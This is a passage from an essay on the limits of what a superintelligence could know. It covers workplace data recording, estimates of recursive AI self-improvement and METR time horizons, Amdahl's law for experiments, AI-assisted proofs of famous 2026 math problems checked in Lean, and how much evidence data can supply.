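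Workers may resist because the recordings could help to replace them. At a textile factory in the Indian city of Karur, Shoba Kirubakaran packed aprons with a camera recording her hands. She learned from a reporter for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) that the footage was for training robots. Meta's staff knew what their employer was recording, and many objected. According to heise online's *After protests*, some repeatedly ignored the request for consent and others found ways to switch the software off. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that after 1,500 workers signed a petition, Meta let employees pause the tracking for 30 minutes at a time. Turner's *Meta Pauses AI Training Scheme Over Employee Data Access* reports that Meta paused the whole programme about two months after the launch because employees may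 have had access to some of their colleagues' data.

It is harder to find a limit that holds even in principle. The best candidate is knowledge that doesn't exist until people act. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists this among the reasons why Hayek's argument still holds despite AI. A baker may not know whether the neighbours will pay £6 for a rye loaf until there is one in the window, and the neighbours may not know either. Recording more data wouldn't reveal their decision before they had made it. A machine could predict the decision, or it could open a bakery and find out, but that would be an experiment, and it would have to wait for customers to decide.

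### A technician's skill

Suppose a technician who repairs supermarket fridges wears a camera, a microphone and gloves that measure force, and the employer records every repair and whether the fridge breaks down again. A model trained on these records could learn which rattle means a worn bearing, even if the technician can't describe the sound. It could also learn things the technician doesn't find out, because technicians seldom hear what happened to a fridge a year later.

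Rare faults would be harder to learn. If a fault occurs once in 20,000 jobs, a company with records of 100,000 jobs will have about five examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people still do better than machines on some rare cases, but they expect this advantage to shrink. More recordings would help, and so would a system that could diagnose new faults by reasoning from how fridges work.

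Other gaps come from the shop and the technician. Perhaps the shop's manager unplugs the fridge at night to save money, and the technician knows because they once visited late. The system could learn this by asking or by adding a sensor to the plug, if it thought to. The technician may also keep quiet about a shortcut that makes them hard to replace, or leave the camera off during a botched repair. Better pay or a guarantee of future work might persuade them to share the shortcut.

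If the technician meets a fault that nobody has seen before, there is no answer for the system to extract. The technician will have to find one by trial and error. The system would probably need fewer attempts, but it would still need a way to test its ideas on the fridge.

### One worker's wage tomorrow

The second test question was what wage a given worker would accept tomorrow. That figure is probably not recorded anywhere. A system could estimate a range from the worker's past pay, rent and recent job applications, and from what similar people have accepted, though privacy law would block its access to some of those records.

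Asking workers for the lowest wage they would accept isn't reliable, because someone who would work for £150 a day has a good reason to say £170. An employer can remove that reason with a lottery. The worker names a minimum, and a computer then draws a wage at random between £100 and £200. If the draw is at least as high as the minimum, the worker gets the job at the wage drawn. Otherwise there is no job. If this worker says £170 and the draw is £160, they miss out on a wage they would gladly have taken. If they say £130, they may have to work for £140, which is less than they wanted. The worker therefore does best by giving the true figure, £150. The method requires a real job, and the employer may overpay or end up with nobody.

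A worker's honest answer tonight can also be out of date by morning if another employer calls or a child falls ill. Many people have never settled on an exact figure, so there may be none to find until they have to choose. A superintelligence with good records could probably name a fairly narrow range today, but to get the exact figure it would have to run the lottery tomorrow and let the worker decide.

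## How much speed and self-improvement would add

If nobody has answered a question, a machine would have to find the answer itself. Many forecasts assume that it soon could, because it would keep redesigning itself and think thousands of times faster than its makers. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but his argument left out how hard each improvement would be to find. Researchers have recently used models to try to estimate this difficulty.

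### The self-improvement loop

The loop begins when AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. A company runs as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies look for better software, which here means everything except the chips, including training methods and data. Once they have found enough improvements, the same chips can do twice as much research, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvements. Models of this loop usually hold the number of chips fixed, because new chip factories take years to build, while a company can use better software almost at once.

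The workforce grows with each round of improvement, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. The research group Forethought compares these two effects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) using a number, r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Quality means roughly how much research a fixed set of chips can do.

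Suppose that one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and that two papers are enough to double the number of researchers the chips can run. The first doubling takes two months. If the second takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress is fading. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better, and the time they take depends enormously on r:

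| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 3 times as much | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | about 19 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2, 2 and 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.71 | 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | 7.5 months |

With an r of 1.71, the doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit into eight months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall as the software approached the best that the chips could run. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Progress can still be fast at first if r is below one. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the software becomes about 30 times better in the first ten months.

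### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. The research group Epoch AI got 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought first estimated that r for AI software in general might be between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because the historical figures come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year.

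That correction may be too small. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) gives central estimates of r, based on counts of published papers, that are all above one. But Ho and Whitfill also estimate that a 1% increase in computing power for experiments raises research output by about 0.67%, which leaves only a third of the effect for the researchers themselves. If the number of researchers grew while the chips stayed the same, r would be a third of its historical value. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives historical values of 1.2 to 1.9, so r would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would fade.

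Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The same historical data can support either this acceleration or a slowdown, depending on how much progress good researchers can make without more computing power.

Forethought thinks AI researchers could often work around limited computing power. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training a new model can take three months or more, but a company could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. There may still be a limit to how much faster progress can get. Forethought's *Will Compute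 Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in any of these estimates, including their own. For example, a count of papers on language misses ideas that came from research on vision. They would rather see experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

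A different calculation suggests that the loop can't yet sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measured capability with an index that combines many tests, on which GPT-5 scores about 150. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since companies began using AI agents to write code, though they think the figure has been rising. They also point out that AI could improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other work. A system wouldn't learn anything about dark matter, for example, by finding a cheaper way to train its successor.

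### Objections to runaway growth

The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace. He gave six arguments for this doubt in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), and Yampolskiy replied to each in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

Walsh first argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that an old Intel 286 processor can't recognise live speech but could if it ran faster. The processor is the better example. It shows that speed helps a machine that already has a working method, but not that speed will supply the method.

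Walsh also sees no reason why runaway growth should begin at human-level intelligence. Yampolskiy replies that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation that a computer can. But a very simple computer with enough memory could do the same, and simple computers haven't started to redesign themselves.

Both writers think Walsh's argument about "meta-intelligence" is among the strongest. Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, and that in 2016 the programs that had learned to recognise speech had done nothing to improve machine learning. Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. Events since then support Yampolskiy's reply. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's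 research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

The argument about diminishing returns is partly mathematical. If a system's first improvement adds half of its original intelligence, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, it can improve for ever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy points out that other shrinking gains have no limit, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. But that sum takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10, so gains that shrink this way could continue for ever and still be too slow to count as an explosion.

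Walsh's last two arguments are that physics limits any machine, and that no amount of improvement lets a computer solve problems provably beyond all computers. Yampolskiy thinks the physical limits may be too far away to matter, and says a machine needn't solve impossible problems to count as superintelligent. This is a good defence of superintelligence, but it implies that such a machine wouldn't know everything.

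Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single quantity. He wrote that there are many kinds of thinking, that a mind can't be best at all of them, and that there is no evidence that any of them can grow without limit. He also found that AI researchers had no agreed measure that could show exponential growth. His argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that use a single number for intelligence. It is less effective against Bostrom's definition, which requires only that a machine beat people in every important field, not that it be the best possible mind in any of them.

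### What the latest measurements show

One measure does now show exponential growth. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that public models could reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

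The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% each time, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that models get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

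Computers can check the answers to most of these tasks, which helps developers as well as testers. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, a model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. This is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, but all three mainly cover programming and mathematics.

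The other recent finding concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a year of progress at the faster rate typically raises the probability a model gives the correct next token by about 17%, compared with about 2% at the slower rate.

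AI may have contributed to this fast rate, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research and a backlog of computing power at about the same time. If so, the rate may not last.

Loss also leaves out a lot of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two general measures of capability show no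 break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

Neither measurement gives a value for r, because neither records how much research went into each gain. METR came closer when it studied Anthropic from the inside. Its central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the speed-up (as summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the reasoning very well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

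Time horizons and loss also don't measure how long a system would have to wait for anything outside its computers.

### What speed can't shorten

Kelly's essay *Thinkism* (2008) is named after the belief that thinking is all that discovery requires. He argued that no intelligence could find out how the body ages just by reading the existing research, because somebody also has to do experiments, and these can go no faster than the cells involved.

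A formula from computer engineering shows how much this matters. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. For a research project, the same reasoning gives:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here w is the share of the project spent waiting on the outside world, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to a little over three days, but the year of waiting remains. The project is only about 9.9 times faster, and even infinitely fast thought wouldn't make it more than ten times faster. If half the project is waiting, faster thinking can at most double its speed.

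Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is far more optimistic about AI than Kelly, but his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes a similar point. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and so do factories.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
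- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict well.
- People set limits through laws, clinical trials and their own reluctance to change.
- The laws of physics restrict how fast signals travel and how densely engineers can pack a chip.

Amodei still expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the normal pace, and Amdahl's formula gives roughly the same speedup if a tenth of the original time is spent waiting.

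In drug development, the share may be larger. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A superintelligence might have designed the drug in an afternoon, but it would still need to find patients, treat them and see whether they kept more of their breathing capacity than patients who didn't get the drug.

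### Ways to wait less

Amdahl's formula treats the amount of waiting as fixed, but a clever researcher can often reduce it. Suppose one of 1,024 bottles is contaminated and each test takes a day. Testing the bottles one at a time could take almost three years. A better method takes one day and doesn't require especially fast thinking. The laboratory numbers the bottles from 0 to 1,023, writes each number as ten binary digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. The laboratory then tests all ten mixtures at once. Reading each contaminated mixture as a 1 and each clean one as a 0 gives the number of the bad bottle.

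This method combines two of the usual replies to Kelly's argument, better experiments and many experiments at once. Simulation is a third reply. Engineers can test a thousand wing shapes on a computer and build only the best few, because they know the equations for air flow well. Nobody has equations like that for a whole human body, and building a good simulation of one would take many measurements. But the simulation could then replace some experiments. Amodei expects intelligence to find more and more such ways around its obstacles.

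He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly better than nothing. If a drug's effect is twice as large and patients vary as much as before, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect it. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs could therefore run smaller trials and finish recruiting sooner. These replies are convincing for most research, and they suggest that today's timetables are a poor guide to how long a superintelligence would need, but they don't help much when the question is about a long period of time.

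### People and organisations

Some of the delay has causes other than experiments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, much as METR found with its test designs.

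Their argument is mostly about what happens after a discovery. A machine could know how to run a hospital better years before any hospital changed its rotas, and that delay wouldn't make the machine less knowledgeable. Delays would slow its learning when it needed people's help. For a trial to go ahead, a hospital has to agree to it, an ethics committee has to approve it, and patients have to volunteer. A government could speed some of this up, as several did for Covid vaccines, but a patient's right to refuse is worth keeping even if it slows research.

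### A drug after ten years

The third test question was whether a new drug is safe after ten years of use, when no patient has taken it for that long. A shorter trial with more patients can't answer this. If 3,000 people take a drug for a year and none has a certain side effect, doctors can be about 95% confident that the side effect occurs in fewer than one person in 1,000 in the first year. With ten times as many patients, doctors could detect much rarer side effects, but they would still have no data on the tenth year.

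Some harms take many years to appear. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked a rare cancer in young women to diethylstilbestrol, a hormone drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. A trial that ended at birth could not have found this link, however many mothers took part.

A superintelligence could still make a good prediction by studying how the drug works, looking for early signs of damage in the first patients, and comparing it with older drugs that have long safety records. If 200 older drugs had looked equally safe at the same stage, and four of them had turned out to be dangerous within ten years, the new drug would have about a 98% chance of being safe. A better understanding of the body might raise that estimate. For a patient with a fatal lung disease, 98% would be more than enough to start treatment. To confirm the prediction, though, the system would have to wait until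 patients had taken the drug for ten years.

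## Open problems that can be settled from existing evidence

A mathematical proof starts from axioms that people have already written down, so a system that thinks faster can finish one sooner, without waiting for patients to age or cells to grow. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous math problems this way. Scientists also have huge stores of data that nobody has fully examined, but a scientific question may depend on something nobody has measured.

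### Four results from 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Three points can form three such pairs, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four points can form five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

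Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has a one-page disproof of a version of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. It shows that for any constant C, however large, there are sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs one unit apart. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* translates the disproof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

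The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with a small part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) proves that it can. Smithsonian Magazine describes the paper's example as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti.

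According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the fluid in this example starts at rest. A fluid at rest moves only if something pushes it, so the proof relies on an outside force. Two of the official problem's four versions allow such a force, and a proof of any one version counts as a solution. But this proof doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

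About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at the same time. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that, besides exchanging messages, they could only read a stored copy of the Internet and run code. They found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which would have cost about $6.5 million at the price Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) used for OpenAI's best public model.

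The agents had some human work to build on. Scientific American traces the approach to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had taken it up and, with a lot of help from AI, proved on 15 August that the simpler equations for a fluid without friction can break down. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the great open problems. It says its agents saw none of the pair's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The rumour itself was useful because it suggested the problem was within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing.

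The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error stays close to the square root of that number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Riemann connected these errors with the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which it equals zero. He hypothesized that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line.

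Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three stages. The first and hardest shows that a certain sum over the primes stays small throughout some stretches of the number line, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far along it. The second shows that the sum could not behave this way if any zero lay to the right of Riemann's line. The third rules out zeros to the left, because zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs.

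In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

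### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Nobody has read it from beginning to end, but nobody needs to in order to find out whether it is correct. Lean's kernel, a small core program, compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

The code might still prove a different theorem from the one its title states, or the kernel might have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, explains how volunteers dealt with both risks. They used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem matched the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had already examined the wording of that statement. The volunteers also ran several checkers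 that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false result, as long as standard set theory is sound.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, though Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that some mathematicians use the same name for an even broader version.

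### The Millennium problems that remain

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Grigori Perelman solved the first, the original Poincaré conjecture, in 2002–2003. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were also on the list, which left four open on 5 December 2026:

- P versus NP asks whether a computer that can quickly check a solution to a problem could always find one quickly too.
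- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture proposes a way to tell whether equations such as y² = x³ − 2 have infinitely many solutions in fractions.
- The Hodge conjecture says that certain features of shapes given by equations always come from simpler shapes that equations can also describe.
- The Yang–Mills problem asks for a rigorous mathematical basis for the kind of theory physicists use for nuclear forces, and a proof that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

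In September OpenAI set its agents to work on all the Millennium problems then open, and on a few others. The agents used more than half of their 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. They failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge and Claude proved it less than three months later, so the agents' failure on the four Millennium problems that remain open is only weak evidence that those are out of reach. OpenAI also released hundreds of other proofs in October, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in computer science.

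The institute hasn't awarded a prize for either of the new solutions. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that a solution must first appear in a refereed journal or similar, and that mathematicians must then have at least two years to examine it and must come to accept it.

### Knowing a theorem without understanding it

Alpöge also tried to produce an ordinary written proof, but the version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) quotes him calling it a "massive, unreadable travesty", and he decided not to publish it. Maier notes that Alpöge himself hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on formal proofs, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

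The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement enormously significant historically, but expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be hard. The institute says its rules rest on two principles, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians need proofs they can grasp and share. Such a proof gives readers their own reasons to believe the theorem, so they don't have to take anyone's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede admit that mathematicians often take each other's word about fields outside their own, but a mathematician who doubts an ordinary proof can, in principle, check it alone.

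Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, takes the opposite view, that we now know the hypothesis is true even without the "hows" or "whys". That seems right if knowledge is justified true belief, as the traditional account holds. The hypothesis is true, mathematicians believe it, and their justification is stronger than it is for most published theorems, which only a few people have checked by eye. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the checks. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians have been telescope and astronomer in one, and that AI is separating the two roles. Astronomers have long known about galaxies they could see only with instruments.

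A readable proof can also be wrong. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo claimed a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. The whole argument also depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful even without understanding the proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that the proofs of hundreds of other theorems assume it. Mathematicians can now treat those theorems as settled without reading Alpöge's code.

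Understanding would let them see, for example, which parts of the argument would work for other functions. They have made some progress towards it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, along with a longer edition for human readers. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* ("The Riemann proof's code has just been cut by 99.5%"), estimates that an ordinary written version of the short edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. Jay also reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them well-known theories that nobody had written in Lean.

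Rubinstein used three AI systems to produce a 265-page guide, but its argument depends on thirteen statements that the guide doesn't prove. The company Axiom extended the method to a wider family of problems within ten days of the announcement. That extension is valid only if three published theorems hold. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett, thinks the most valuable stage comes when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

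This debate is mainly about what people understand. A machine could understand a proof that no person understands. If it could shorten the proof, extend it and identify which steps depend on which, that would be good evidence that it understood the proof. Claude has helped with work of this kind, but people chose the goals and directed much of the work.

### A webcam and a falling apple

Science needs input, which a mathematician can do without. Mukunda (2026) writes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that "intelligence needs input." The question is how much a very intelligent system would need.

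Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superintelligence, suggested in his story *That Alien Message* (2008) that such a mind would need very little evidence. In the story, a humanity much cleverer than today's notices the stars changing in a pattern that encodes pictures. People turn out to live in a computer simulation and to think far faster than the beings who run it, so they have a very long time to study each picture. They work out a good deal about the physics of the outside world from just a few pictures.

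Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

One objection is that many laws fit three frames of a falling apple. A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second, so the third comes a fifteenth of a second after the first. An apple dropped at the first frame will have fallen about 2.2 centimetres by then. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory corrects Newton's by around one part in a billion, which over that distance is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. The frames therefore can't show which of the two theories is right, and they fit any other law that gives the apple the same acceleration. The blogger titotal made a similar case at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce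 general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023).

Choosing the simplest law that fits is a good rule, but it can fail. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, then one, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling fits these numbers and predicts 32 regions for six points, but six points give at most 31. A mathematician can work this out from the known rules of geometry, but a physicist who had only the first five numbers, and didn't know what produced them, would have to measure the sixth.

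The objection doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky, who says only that the machine would think of relativity. It might do so by working through a long list of simple mathematical theories, but then the apple would have contributed very little. The machine would still need other evidence to find out which theory was true.

Sometimes people already have the evidence needed to settle an open problem. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law allowed. Astronomers spent decades looking for an unseen planet that might be causing this. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained the extra motion without a new planet. Physicists had the measurements for 56 years before they had the theory. A superintelligence in 1860 might have found the theory much sooner.

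### Counting evidence in bits

We can be more exact about what a set of observations can settle. To compare two hypotheses, A and B, divide the probability of an observation if A is true by its probability if B is true:

bits of evidence for A over B = log₂(probability if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)

An observation that is twice as likely under hypothesis A as under hypothesis B gives one bit of evidence for A, and one that is eight times as likely gives three. An observation that is equally likely under both gives none.

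Each bit can halve the number of equally likely hypotheses. Ten bits can therefore distinguish among 1,024 hypotheses, just as ten tests were enough to find one contaminated bottle among 1,024. Twenty bits can distinguish among about a million. Yudkowsky accepts in his essay that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. He thinks people learn far less from their data than this limit allows, which is probably true.

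Most data supply much less than one bit of evidence per bit of storage. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Recording a toss takes one bit, but if the coin is biased, each toss supplies only about 0.03 bits of evidence on average, so it takes about 340 tosses to collect ten bits. A superintelligence that had seen only 20 tosses would usually remain unsure, because the record would contain no further evidence.

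Thinking can't supply evidence that nobody recorded, but scientists can learn more from old data by working out what each hypothesis predicts. Mercury's orbit, for example, wasn't evidence for general relativity until Einstein calculated what the theory predicted for it.

### New discoveries in old data

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson formed a medical hypothesis by reading other people's published research. Some papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn cold and white, tended to have unusually thick blood. Others reported that fish oil made blood thinner. Hardly anyone had read both, so Swanson was the first to suggest fish oil as a treatment. A small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. A system that had read every medical paper could look for millions of such connections.

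Biologists have even larger collections of data. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. One agent working at the same rate would have needed more than two years. The agents didn't have to collect any samples because the databases already existed.

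It is less clear who found the system first. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

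The dispute affects what the result shows about AI, as well as who gets credit. If the agents worked independently, the result shows that AI can find such a system in public data within a day, but it is much weaker evidence of that if people steered them towards the right place. Either way, the Copenhagen team's work suggests that the DNA databases contained enough information to reveal the system.

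As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did, and the existing evidence may not be enough to explain it. A superintelligence might predict their function from the DNA that encodes them, by working out each enzyme's shape and comparing it with the shapes of enzymes that biologists understand. If several functions fitted equally well, somebody would have to make the enzymes in a laboratory and test them.

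### What dark matter consists of

The fourth test question was what dark matter is made of. Astronomers think there is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. They know of it only through its gravity, which depends on how much of it there is and where, and hardly at all on what it is made of. So their enormous quantity of data contains very little information about its composition. The candidates range from particles far lighter than an electron to black holes heavier than a mountain.

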